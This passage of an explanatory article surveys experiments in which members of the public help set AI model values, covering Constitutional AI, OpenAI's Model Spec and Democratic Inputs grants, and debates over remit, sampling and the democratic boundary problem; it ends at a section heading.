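# Democratic-Input Experiments for Setting AI Values and the Procedural Choices Behind Them

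## What a democratic-input experiment is

A democratic-input experiment is a trial in which members of the public help decide how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should behave. AI companies and civic groups have run such trials since 2023, mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The organiser, which may be a company, a civic group, a government or a partnership of these, recruits a sample of people and asks them what the system should do. It then turns their answers into something a developer can use, such as a list of principles, a ranking of risks or amendments to a company document. In one experiment, the developer trained a model on the result.

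### Why developers looked for a procedure

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. To make it a usable assistant, developers train it further by rewarding some answers over others, and somebody has to decide which answers to reward. That decision is partly about fact or skill and partly about values. For example, if a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant could simply write the plan or first raise the ethics of selling tobacco. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses this example and counts the ethical preamble as a violation of the company's rules. Another developer could decide the other way without making a technical mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that a more intelligent model would not remove the difficulty, because intelligence alone does not determine which ethical trade-offs to make.

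Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) write in *Constitutional AI* that AI developers "cannot avoid choosing some set of principles", even if the principles stay hidden. They were hidden in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method of the time. Paid raters compared tens of thousands of pairs of answers, and no reader could work out from the labels what the model was learning to favour. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), a short policy memo, acknowledges that a small number of developers set most of the values in AI models, "with little opportunity for the public to weigh in".

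In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel argued against trying to find the correct moral theory and build it into AI. He gave two reasons. First, no existing theory looks like the whole truth, since every major candidate in Western philosophy either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known situations or leaves too much undecided. Second, even if someone found the true theory, reasonable people would still hold contrasting beliefs about how to live, and Gabriel follows the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that evidence and argument will not bring them all to one view. A developer that encoded a single moral doctrine in a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel thinks could end in a form of domination.

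Gabriel therefore asked whether there is a fair way to choose values when people disagree, rather than which values are true. He considered three approaches. Developers could look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, with human rights as the leading candidate. They could ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. Or they could combine or debate people's actual views through voting and civic discussion. Democratic-input experiments take this third approach. For Gabriel, its particular attraction is legitimacy, because a vote can show both that people have endorsed a principle and that good reasons support it. He also set a high standard for the procedure, which should give no party an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, produce detailed and lasting guidance, and cope with the possibility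 that most people are morally mistaken. The last condition is hard to meet for any method that relies on people's current opinions.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that if a developer could prove its rules were correct, the proof would justify applying them to everyone. Nobody has such a proof, which leaves what they call a justificatory gap. Advocates of democratic methods hope to fill this gap with a political justification, which is that the people affected by the rules had a say in making them. Another argument is that public input produces better rules, but Steingrüber and Baum are less convinced by it. It often relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which states that a majority becomes almost certain to pick the correct option as the number of voters grows. The theorem assumes that voters judge independently and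 are each more often right than wrong. It also assumes that a correct option exists, which is one of the things in doubt when people turn to democratic methods. The case for the experiments therefore rests mainly on fairness. But Steingrüber and Baum warn that an approach can be democratic in name only. Whether a given survey or vote is actually democratic depends on its design.

### Constitutional AI

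Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, has an obvious place for public input because it replaces most human judgements about harm with a written list of principles, the "constitution", which a model applies. Bai and colleagues start with a model that follows instructions but hasn't been trained to avoid harm, and give it prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke bad answers. In their example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. They then use stock instructions to have the model criticise its answer and write a better one, in which it calls the hacking an invasion of privacy and advises against it. They can repeat this cycle several times, drawing a principle at random from the constitution at each step. They then fine-tune a model on the revised answers.

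In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the better one in a multiple-choice question that includes one of the principles. The developers combine these choices with human ratings of helpfulness to train a preference model, which can score any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers that score well. For harmlessness, people supply about ten sentences and a few worked examples instead of tens of thousands of labels.

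Bai and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had chosen those sentences "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them. This is easy to attempt because an organiser can replace the list without changing the rest of the method. However, the method does not settle who should write the list. As Steingrüber and Baum point out, Constitutional AI is a technique for putting values into a model, and it works equally well with principles from a panel of philosophers or from a sample of the public.

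The word "constitution" can be misleading here. At a Harvard panel in September 2026, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain noted that Anthropic itself says its document is not a constitution in the law-school sense, one "flowing from the governed" (Harvard Gazette, *One effort to safeguard humanity*, 2026). In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with an 84-page text. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a shift from rules to reasons, with the new text meant to teach the model why it should act in certain ways. According to Anthropic, Claude now uses the constitution to generate training material and rank possible responses. More than a dozen outside reviewers, including a California judge and a Vatican official, commented on the text, but they were not a sample of the public. A written principle also affects a model's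 behaviour only as far as the training succeeds. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think-tank, told the Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows its constitution 100 per cent of the time.

### The Model Spec

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI published the first version in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly since. The *Model Spec* (2025) is in the public domain, so anyone may copy or adapt it. The document centres on a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's hard rules rank highest, and no developer or user can override them, so the model should refuse a request for help with a bomb whatever else the conversation contains. Defaults rank below these rules and set how a model should behave when nobody has asked for anything different. A user can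 override the default against abusive language, for example, by asking for a good-natured roasting. The document also includes short sample exchanges for borderline cases, usually with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer.

A new principle in the early Anthropic constitution goes straight into the training signal through Constitutional AI, whereas a change to OpenAI's Model Spec revises a description of intended behaviour. That description is usually up to three months ahead of what the models currently do, and OpenAI uses a range of training methods to bring them into line with it. OpenAI says the Model Spec is written mainly for human readers. Anyone at the company may propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording. Public feedback prompts some revisions, as do faults that staff find in testing, changes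 in safety policy and new products.

### Survey, voting platform, assembly

Organisers have collected the public's views in different ways, and the choice of method affects what sort of opinion they get. In a survey, the organiser writes the questions and each participant answers alone. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts, each with four candidate answers. Three of the answers were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions, and the fourth came from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Participants ranked the four, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. This method gives the organiser detailed, comparable data on concrete cases, but it also lets the organiser set the agenda. OpenAI lists its selection of prompts among the study's limits because the prompts shaped the feedback.

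An online voting platform lets participants set part of the agenda. On Polis, the open-source platform that Anthropic used, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Software groups participants who vote alike, so the organiser can look for statements supported across groups. For Anthropic's experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) altered the platform to require 30 votes from participants before they could add a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. The 1,002 participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues place such "wiki-surveys" between two schools of democratic theory: social choice theory, which is about adding up preferences, and deliberative theory, which emphasises discussion and the exchange of reasons.

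Participants in Anthropic's experiment used Polis to read and vote on one another's statements, but they could not debate them. Anthropic's memo describes Polis as a platform for "online deliberative processes". Huang and colleagues, writing about the same experiment, list deliberation between participants as an improvement for future work, and their description fits the design better.

A citizens' assembly is a fairly small group of people, drawn by lot, who are given time and information and discuss a matter before they decide. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes one for the United States. After three months of briefing, 100 people serving two-year terms would select three model constitutions from a pool of submissions, and the government would reserve federal contracts for models that adhere to one of them. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People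 Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants an assembly that represents humanity at large and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Unlike a survey of first reactions, an assembly can show what people think once they have studied a question. But it includes far fewer people, and whoever prepares the briefing has a good deal of influence. In Frazier's plan, AI experts from government and industry would compile it.

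The Collective Intelligence Project, a civic research group, uses the term "alignment assembly" for any public-input process tied to a decision about AI, regardless of these distinctions. Its assemblies with OpenAI and Anthropic both used online voting tools.

### The main experiments

The table lists the most relevant experiments. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, an overview of its 2023 pilots, covers the risk assembly and the Taiwanese one but doesn't say how many people took part in either. It also lists a pilot with policymakers at the White House's Summit for Democracy and another for the Creative Commons foundation on the use of openly licensed work in AI training. Neither was about how a model should behave.

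| Experiment | Organiser | Participants | Tool | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-prioritisation assembly (2023) | Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI | Members of the US public; number not stated | Wiki-survey | Ranked list of the risks that concern people most |
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project | 1,002 US adults | Modified Polis | A "Public" constitution and a model trained on it |
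| Democratic Inputs grants (2023–24) | Outside teams with OpenAI funding | Varied by team | Varied by team | Prototype procedures |
| Taiwan's assembly (2023) | Ministry of Digital Affairs with the Collective Intelligence Project | Number not stated | vTaiwan, an existing public consultation process | Material for a government ideas contest and for policy on generative AI |
| Model Spec survey (2025) | OpenAI | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Survey with ranked answers | Proposed changes to the Model Spec, some of which OpenAI adopted |

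The experiments produced different kinds of output. Only Collective Constitutional AI produced a trained model, and it was for a research comparison. Anthropic trained a second model on its own "Standard" constitution and held everything else constant, including the random seed. The Model Spec survey contributed to a document that OpenAI applies to its products, but only after internal review. A ranked list of risks affects model behaviour even less directly, although the Collective Intelligence Project expected it to inform model evaluations and release criteria.

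### The choices an organiser makes

Behind every row of the table lies a series of decisions that somebody took before, during and after the public's involvement. Huang and colleagues were candid about this. They published a flowchart of their main design decisions, called several of them subjective, and said that they had tried to keep each one as neutral as possible towards the outcome. In the order in which they arise, the choices are:

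1. **Remit**: which questions the process may answer. Collective Constitutional AI covered principles for a chatbot's behaviour and left out how the company governs itself.
2. **Sample**: whose views count. Anthropic and its partner recruited American adults; OpenAI went to 19 countries but required participants to read English.
3. **Wording**: what participants see. The Polis exercise opened with 21 seed statements, which the organisers wrote or adapted before the public began.
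4. **Counting**: how many votes become one result. An organiser can rank statements by their total support or by their support across differing groups.
5. **Translation**: how the result becomes something a developer can use. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
6. **Uptake**: what the organiser does with the result. OpenAI adopted some of the changes that its survey suggested, deferred others and set others aside.

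The public made none of these six choices, which leads critics to raise an objection called the procedural regress. If reasonable disagreement about values makes it wrong for a company to settle them alone, then reasonable disagreement about samples, wording and counting rules makes it equally wrong for the company to settle those alone. A second procedure could settle the design of the first, but it would need its own remit, sample and counting rule, which would call for a third procedure, and so on without end.

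## Deciding what the public may decide

Before an organiser recruits anyone, somebody has to commission the process and set its remit. In the 2023 experiments on how chatbots should behave, an AI company usually commissioned the process and had a large say in its remit. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme is the best-documented example, because the company published its call for proposals, its reasons for limiting the subject and a summary of what it learned.

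### The Democratic Inputs call

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each to teams that would test a democratic way of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. The rules had to stay "within the bounds defined by the law". OpenAI's call, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), did not specify which country's law, although one of its sample questions was about topics on which laws differ from place to place.

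A second limit mattered more. The grants covered only model behaviour, and OpenAI's reason was practical. A developer can change a model to follow the participants' policy, give the changed version to some users and the original to others, and compare the results (an A/B test). OpenAI acknowledged that a democratic process could also deal with the economic impact of AI, the distribution of its benefits and guidelines for its use. It even wrote that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but it did not put deployment on the list of subjects. The list had eight questions, here in shortened form:

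- How far should an assistant adapt to a user's tastes?
- How should it respond to questions about public figures' viewpoints?
- When, if ever, may it give medical, financial or legal advice?
- When, if ever, should it offer emotional support?
- May a model that reads images identify a person's gender, race, emotions or name?
- How should an image generator depict "a CEO" or "a nurse" when the user gives no further detail?
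- What principles should apply where human rights meet local cultural or legal differences?
- Which kinds of content should developers limit or refuse?

Applicants could add their own questions, though OpenAI encouraged them to avoid ones with simple yes-or-no answers. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October and release its code under an open-source licence. Winners were due to hear in mid-July, so they would have about three months. OpenAI named eight factors for judging applications: how a team would measure the quality of its method, keep out trolls and fake accounts, include people of varied backgrounds, protect minority opinions, moderate fairly, work at large scale, produce usable results and make the process easy to understand and trust. None of these was about letting participants choose the subject. OpenAI preferred online methods because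 they could work at larger scale, and accepted that they would lose some of the benefits of meeting in person.

OpenAI also told applicants that it did not intend the results to bind its decisions, "at least for now", and that it cared more about improving the process than about the answers. The programme was therefore mainly a competition to design better procedures, even though participants would spend their time on questions about medical advice or emotional support.

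OpenAI's grant programme received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. According to the company's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), a joint committee of its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten winning teams, whose members came from 12 countries. The public had no influence on the selection. VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* reported that the programme's advisers included the political scientist Hélène Landemore, who has since proposed a global assembly on AI.

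The teams presented their prototypes at OpenAI in September 2023. In the company's recording, *Democratic Inputs to AI: Grant Recipient Demo Day* (2023), one OpenAI speaker said that "we need to seriously question who has the authority and legitimacy" to create a democratic system for AI, and that this was why the company had given the teams the task. But OpenAI's committee had chosen the teams, so giving them the task did not settle who has that authority and legitimacy.

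### Ten teams, mostly one design

OpenAI (2023) collected the teams' code and reports in a public repository.

| Project | Team | What the team tried |
|---|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | University of Washington | Guiding models with a collection of judged example cases |
| Collective Dialogues | Remesh and peace-building researchers | Drafting policies from large online dialogues, with AI assistance |
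| Deliberation at Scale | Dutch consortium, now Dembrane | Group discussion in video calls that an AI facilitates |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | Meaning Alignment Institute | Chatbot interviews about people's values, which the team linked in a "moral graph" for training |
| Aligned | Energize AI | Live, large-scale rating of guidelines for AI |
| Generative Social Choice | Harvard University | Condensing many free-text opinions into a short, representative set |
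| Inclusive.AI | University of Illinois and partners | Decision-making by underserved groups, with several voting methods |
| Making AI Transparent and Accountable | Rappler, a Philippine news organisation | Linking AI-moderated online groups with in-person ones |
| Ubuntu-AI | University of Michigan and partners | A platform that pays African artists whose work trains AI |
| Recursive Public | vTaiwan and Chatham House | Repeated rounds of consultation across connected groups |

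The projects vary less than the table suggests. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, analysed the call and the ten reports and heard from members of six teams. They found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis, the voting platform that Anthropic used. They attributed the similarity to OpenAI's call, which required large numbers of participants and gave a hypothetical system of this kind as an example. They also identified six assumptions that most teams shared with OpenAI: participation must be able to grow to a large scale, it concerns one general-purpose model, a single format suits everyone, the purpose is to extract abstract principles, those principles should command consensus, and participants should be representative of the public.

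The teams described OpenAI as "admirably hands off" once it had paid the grants. It had less need to intervene because the application form and the selection of teams had already shaped much of their work. But one team told Moats and Ganguly that OpenAI preferred statements phrased as principles about what an AI should or should not do. The procedures did not require this, and a team could equally have asked people what problems AI was causing them and then let them vote on which mattered most.

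The limits were not absolute, though. Ubuntu-AI won a grant even though it dealt with who gets paid when artists' work goes into a model, which is more a question of ownership and money than of how a chatbot should behave. Moats and Ganguly regard it as the only project that tried to give an affected community some ownership of what the model produces and a way to hold it to account.

### What OpenAI learned

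In January 2024 OpenAI reported that many teams had found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. It concluded that a process should reach people's more fundamental values, which are harder to shift, and also run often enough to detect real changes. These aims are in some tension, and OpenAI gave no figures for how large the daily changes were or how many were measurement noise.

Some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people, and that the optimists also viewed AI models' behaviour more favourably in general. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to digital technology. Rappler also had trouble in its discussion groups because speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's own Whisper performed poorly in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

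The next two lessons were about disagreement. In every session of the Collective Dialogues project, a small group strongly objected to stopping an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results that this group strongly rejected. Still, every guideline the team's American participants produced had the support of more than 72 per cent of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents. OpenAI also noted the tension between reaching a single decision and showing the range of opinion. Teams handled this with different ways of voting and summarising.

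Some participants were nervous about AI helping to write policy and wanted to know when and how a process used it. The Collective Dialogues team found that people still trusted a process that combined AI with human steps, such as expert editing or a final vote. On average, 85 per cent of its participants supported a clause under which a policy should be updated regularly as new issues arose. After taking part, people in two of the projects were more likely to think the public capable of helping to guide AI. That is encouraging, but people who have just spent an hour in a well-run discussion are likely to rate it generously, and the teams had an incentive to report success.

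None of the five headings covered which decisions the public should make. OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team to build a system for "collecting and encoding public input on model behavior", so the limit from the grant call carried over into the company's longer-term work.

### The committed audience

The Collective Intelligence Project began its alignment assemblies in February 2023, a few months before OpenAI's call. Its *We should all get to decide what to do about AI* argued that the market incentives of a few firms could not supply a public vision for AI, and that government policy was slow and its tools coarse. It proposed bringing public input directly into the models and the structures that control them. This meant working with an organisation that could act on the result, and the question varied with the partner. With OpenAI, the project asked which risks of language models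 the US public wanted to measure and mitigate.

The project's founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, explained how they chose this question in OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a public conversation with Lama Ahmad of OpenAI. They had gone through the stages of building a model, from training data and human feedback to evaluations (tests of what a model can do and what harm it may cause) and terms of service. They settled on evaluations because many later decisions depend on understanding what a model does, and because a developer can add tests for different groups' worries without first getting the groups to agree. Ahmad at first doubted whether this was the right question, but came to like it because a company could act on the answer. Since few people could say which evaluations they would design, the organisers asked about risks instead and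 planned to translate the answers into evaluations themselves.

The public stage ran for two weeks in June 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project used a wiki-survey platform from the Citizens Foundation, and The GovLab, a research group, contributed expertise in public participation. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a demographically representative sample of 1,000 Americans took part, and OpenAI had agreed beforehand to be a "committed audience". It promised to join a roundtable, consider the findings and respond to them. Six participants attended the roundtable and told the company their concerns directly.

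This is a small but real obligation. An ordinary consultation can end with a report that nobody at the company reads, but a company that has committed to respond must give some reply, which outsiders can compare with the recommendations. The company does not have to adopt any of them. The published terms also include no deadline, no standard for what counts as a good reason to refuse, and no outside body that could object to a poor reply. OpenAI's response takes up less than a page of the full report, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*. A short response can contain a firm promise, but the terms did not require one.

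OpenAI committed to less in its Democratic Inputs grants. It hoped to learn from the teams and use their work in a more ambitious process later, but its grant call included no promise to respond to their participants' recommendations. Moats and Ganguly report that many of the people they spoke to enjoyed the programme but had the impression that the company was not very interested in the results. Some suspected that it already had a plan.

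### How a remit can settle the outcome

Whoever sets the agenda of a vote can influence its result. Suppose 100 people consider a chatbot feature that offers emotional support. Fifty-five want the company to delay it for more testing, but would want warnings if it were released now. Twenty-five want it released now with warnings, and 20 want it released now without them. If all three options are open, delay wins with a majority. But if participants may decide only how a released model behaves, their only choice is between warnings and no warnings, and warnings win by 80 votes to 20. The organiser can truthfully report that four in five participants supported the policy, even though 55 of those 80 people would have preferred a delay.

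The wording of a remit can have a similar effect. OpenAI included the words "if any" in its sample question about emotional support, so participants could have rejected the practice altogether. In the question about pictures of CEOs and nurses, it asked how models should balance diverse against uniform images, which assumes that models should make such pictures.

Rules about what counts as a relevant contribution can also narrow an agenda. Moats and Ganguly cite British public hearings on nuclear power in the 1970s. The hearings required certain kinds of evidence, and activists who wanted to argue that nuclear power made no economic sense had little place in a debate about safety.

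The largest omission from the AI experiments was the decision to release a model. The Collective Intelligence Project lists how and when to release models among the consequential choices that a small share of the affected people now make. The remits also left out how a company earns its money, who owns the data and infrastructure, which customers it accepts, and, most basically, whether to build or use the system at all. Participants could sometimes raise other issues. In the risk assembly, they could add their own statements, and they ranked good governance above any single risk, but this did not give them a vote on when to release a model.

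An organiser may also leave out an issue because it has not thought of it. Moats and Ganguly held a small, informal discussion with teachers in Kolkata, recruited through personal contacts. They expected complaints that ChatGPT's examples were too Western. The teachers were not much bothered by this, but one worried that if schools across the country used the same chatbot to write quizzes, students would learn to predict the questions. One informal group proves little about teachers in general, but it shows how experts can miss a practical issue when they draw up a list. Moats and Ganguly add that participants in an open discussion might decide that their community does not need AI, a conclusion that none of OpenAI's eight questions invited.

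### The charge of market research

Some critics think that experiments with these limits are closer to market research than to democracy. Moats and Ganguly take this comparison from Marci Harris of the civic-technology organisation POPVOX, who argued at a conference that a process is not democratic unless it is binding. The Odyssean Institute makes the same charge in *Why Most Efforts Towards "Democratic AI" Fall Short*, objecting that OpenAI's experiments had no connection to its release decisions, which continued to favour growth. It cites a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense as the kind of choice in which participants had no say.

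OpenAI's account of its reasons gives this criticism some support. In an April 2024 talk to the OpenAI Forum, Teddy Lee, a product manager on the Collective Alignment team, listed reasons for the company to seek public input. He said a model that suits local languages and values is more likely to attract paying customers, which he called "a great business opportunity". He also said models closer to what people want would be less likely to provoke legislators into severe measures. But he also argued that no small group can be trusted to choose well for the rest of humanity. OpenAI evidently had both commercial and democratic reasons, and a process limited to model behaviour could serve both.

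Parts of the criticism go too far. The Odyssean Institute says OpenAI in essence asked how systems like its own could improve democracy, not how to develop them democratically. But the call sought ways to decide the rules of AI systems, and only encouraged applicants to consider how AI might help. Companies also don't usually require their market researchers to publish the findings and give away the code, as OpenAI did. And the institute has its own method to promote, the Odyssean Process, which combines expert advice, modelling and citizen deliberation.

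The central point still holds after these corrections. Good market research can tell a company what people want and improve its product for them without giving them any power over the company. OpenAI openly called the experiments non-binding, and it warned applicants about "participation washing", the use of token consultation to make a decision look publicly approved. Moats and Ganguly accept that this was a pilot and do not doubt the good intentions of the people who ran it. They object that calling it a pilot lets everyone postpone discussing what the eventual procedure should look like, including who would own what.

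### Himmelreich's objection

While critics like Harris think the public gets too little power, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people be more involved in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), he argues that this demand rests on weak grounds. The Odyssean Institute quotes him as also finding such participation "resource intensive", "morally myopic", and the wrong kind of response in theory and in practice. He would rather improve the democratic quality of administrative and executive decisions. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* counts him among those who would leave the task to existing political institutions.

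His proposal has an advantage on the questions that the experiments left out, because a legislature or regulator can make rules about releases, ownership and military contracts without an invitation from the company. The cost of participation is also a fair concern, since OpenAI spent $1 million on grants for ten prototypes, none of which bound it to anything. The proposal's weakness, which the Collective Intelligence Project identified when it began its assemblies, is that policy moves slowly and companies keep making choices about model behaviour in the meantime. OpenAI described its programme as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it.

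In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics more generally. They identify eight initially plausible arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They allow that democratisation may have real drawbacks and warn only against dismissing it too early.

It is hard to satisfy both criticisms. An organiser who doesn't want the process to be called market research has to offer the public more decisions and more power over them. That brings the process closer to the broad participation that Himmelreich thinks wasteful and misguided.

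### The case for a narrow remit

The organisers' defence is that a first trial must be feasible and its result usable. In the conversation with OpenAI, Siddarth drew on her earlier work on data co-operatives, in which people jointly control data about themselves. When she asked people whether they would rather control their data by direct vote or keep things as they were, they disliked both options, because making every decision was exhausting and the existing arrangement gave them no say. She concluded that organisers should know which decision they want to affect before they choose participants, a question and a tool. A remit covering everything about AI would not meet this requirement, because no single person or department could act on the answer.

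Ahmad also gave a reason for caution about the results, which was that a flaw in an untested method could affect a very large number of users if OpenAI trained its models on public input straight away. She conceded that acting slowly has a drawback, because people are less likely to regard a process as legitimate when nothing seems to come of it.

Experience in the grant programme lends the defence some support. At the OpenAI demo day, the Collective Dialogues team said it had started in the United States with an issue that might not have been very contentious, so that it could solve the easy parts first. It then planned to take on the most divisive issues it could find. By January 2024 its guidelines included one on vaccine information, which also won broad support from both parties' voters. Starting narrow had let the team test its method before it tried something harder.

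This is a good argument for a first trial, but it gets weaker each time an organiser repeats the trial with the same limits. OpenAI's 2025 survey again asked people to judge a chatbot's answers, two years after the company acknowledged that the public could decide on much more. A narrow question can still matter. The Collective Intelligence Project hoped that its ranking of risks would inform release criteria, and an organiser could ask the public directly which tests a model must pass before release. That question is specific enough for a company to act on, and the answer could delay a product.

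## Choosing whose views count

Once an organiser has settled the remit, it has to decide whose answers to collect. It must choose which group of people should have a say in how the system behaves, and how to hear from that group without asking every member. These two choices are easy to confuse. Statisticians can help with the second, but even a perfect sample of Americans would not show that Americans were the right people to ask.

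### The boundary problem

Political theorists were arguing about who is entitled to a say long before AI companies faced the question. People who disagree about who may vote can't settle the matter by voting, because they would first have to decide who may take part in that vote. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected this question. Frederick Whelan named it the boundary problem in a 1983 article that Arrhenius calls pioneering.

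The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, uses Northern Ireland to illustrate the problem of deciding who should vote. A treaty on the conflict there could go to the voters of Northern Ireland alone, or also to those of the rest of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic. An old-style Unionist would think the United Kingdom is the proper electorate. An Irish nationalist would regard its borders as arbitrary and a referendum within them as a kind of gerrymandering. Both could be dedicated democrats, and an honest count of the votes would not bring them closer to agreement.

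Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve such disputes by itself, and that its advocates should therefore claim less for it. Arrhenius disagrees. He distinguishes democracy as an ideal for judging institutions from democracy as a practical method of making decisions. He thinks the ideal already contains an answer, the all-affected principle: people relevantly affected by a decision ought to have some influence over it. For example, Icelanders have no claim to influence the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, because it doesn't affect their interests, but they would have a claim to influence the teachers' use of hair spray if it destroyed the ozone layer.

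Dahl and Whelan both noticed that, under this principle, every decision would need its own electorate. Arrhenius accepts that nobody could run a government that way, but he thinks this rules the principle out only as an everyday method, not as a standard. Similarly, a person can judge institutions by how much well-being they produce without calculating the well-being from every action. An organiser who falls short of the standard could still use it to judge one choice of public better than another.

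Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, takes the principle much further. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide and which options they had, so an organiser can't use the outcome to choose the voters. Goodin therefore includes everyone who would probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", which for most decisions means almost everyone in the world. He accepts a worldwide franchise as the ideal but grants that it may be politically impossible. He also grants that it may even be undesirable to pursue at present, because people sympathise so little with distant strangers. The principle also covers people not yet born, for whom somebody else would have to speak.

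*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees with Goodin that his version is the only coherent one, but objects that a principle that includes everyone can no longer draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. If a right to participate comes from having interests at stake, it is also unclear why people with a great deal at stake should get the same vote as people with very little. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower version, which gives a claim to participate only to those actually affected.

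Goodin argues for erring on the side of inclusion because, if people vote purely in their own interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and won't affect the outcome. This is roughly right for a choice between two options. It works less well for the AI experiments, because an organiser may keep only statements that reach a certain level of agreement. Suppose that 90 per cent of affected people agree with a statement, but 40 per cent of the voters have no stake in it and split evenly. Overall agreement is then 74 per cent, which could put the statement below the cut-off. Including too many people can therefore distort the result, although a different counting rule might avoid this.

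### Users, citizens or everyone affected

For an AI system, the narrowest plausible public is the people who use it, since they live with its refusals, tone and mistakes every day. *Defining the demos* argues in general terms that any group of people may regulate their affairs together for mutual benefit, as long as they don't harm outsiders. On this view, a chatbot's users could reasonably decide how formal it should be or how readily it should offer emotional support. Anthropic's policy memo likewise suggests that its method could tailor models to the needs of specific communities.

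Many rules for a chatbot are about people outside the conversation. A user who wants help with a scam may be happy with a model that provides it, but the victim may never have used a chatbot. Arrhenius discusses a similar gap in the idea that only people legally bound by a law should help to make it. Danes are not bound by Swedish rules on maintaining nuclear plants, yet some of those plants stood just across the water from Copenhagen. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) reconstructs the most credible version of the idea that everyone subject to the law should have a vote on it, and finds that even this version has problems.

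A public made up of users would also have been small and unusual when the first experiments ran. According to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023), only 14 per cent of US adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023. Among those who had heard of it, 31 per cent of people under 30 had used it for entertainment, compared with 4 per cent of those aged 65 and over. The user base has grown enormously since, but a company would still influence who belongs to it, and so who could vote, by choosing where to sell its product and at what price. People who stay away because they dislike how the system behaves would have no vote on changing it.

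The second candidate is the citizens or residents of one state. This is the familiar democratic unit, and it has practical advantages: census figures can be used to check a sample, most participants can share a language, and a government could act on the result. Goodin describes a "communitarian" view on which democracy takes such groups as given and concerns only how they govern themselves. He rejects it because people who held it could not object on democratic grounds to a state that gave the vote to one person in a thousand, and would have to say that campaigning for women's suffrage in the name of democracy was a mistake.

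Arrhenius has a more direct objection to using national borders to decide who votes. In his example, the US government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, either over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. It holds a referendum, and Americans vote for the border. If citizenship determines who may vote, this result is democratic. A chatbot's rules are rarely so dangerous, but a company that sells one model in many countries is in a similar position if it consults people in only one of those countries. Americans could choose a rule on political or religious speech that mainly affects people in India.

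The remaining option is to include everyone affected, directly or indirectly, as Steingrüber and Baum do when they illustrate the democratic approach. This is the most defensible answer in principle and the hardest to put into practice. No list of these people exists, many of them have never used a chatbot, and their stakes vary widely. Huang and colleagues note that people who suffer disproportionately from a technology are well placed to recognise its harms. That is a reason to go beyond an equal vote for everyone by seeking these people out and perhaps giving their views extra weight.

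One way out is to match the public to the question, with users deciding on tone and a much wider group deciding on help with fraud. This is more feasible here than in government, where Dahl and Whelan thought it impossible, because an organiser can recruit a new sample for each question, at least if the questions are grouped into a few broad types. However, somebody has to sort the questions, and the sorting would often be contentious. For example, a chatbot's political even-handedness is a matter of taste to the person reading its answers, but it also concerns everybody who lives with the results of an election.

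Huang and colleagues did not claim to have settled whose views should count. They wrote that an organiser should define its public explicitly, to avoid implying that one group's values are universal. They chose US adults partly because several team members were based in the United States and knew it well. That reason is honest and practical, but it is unrelated to who was entitled to a say.

### How Anthropic found 1,002 Americans

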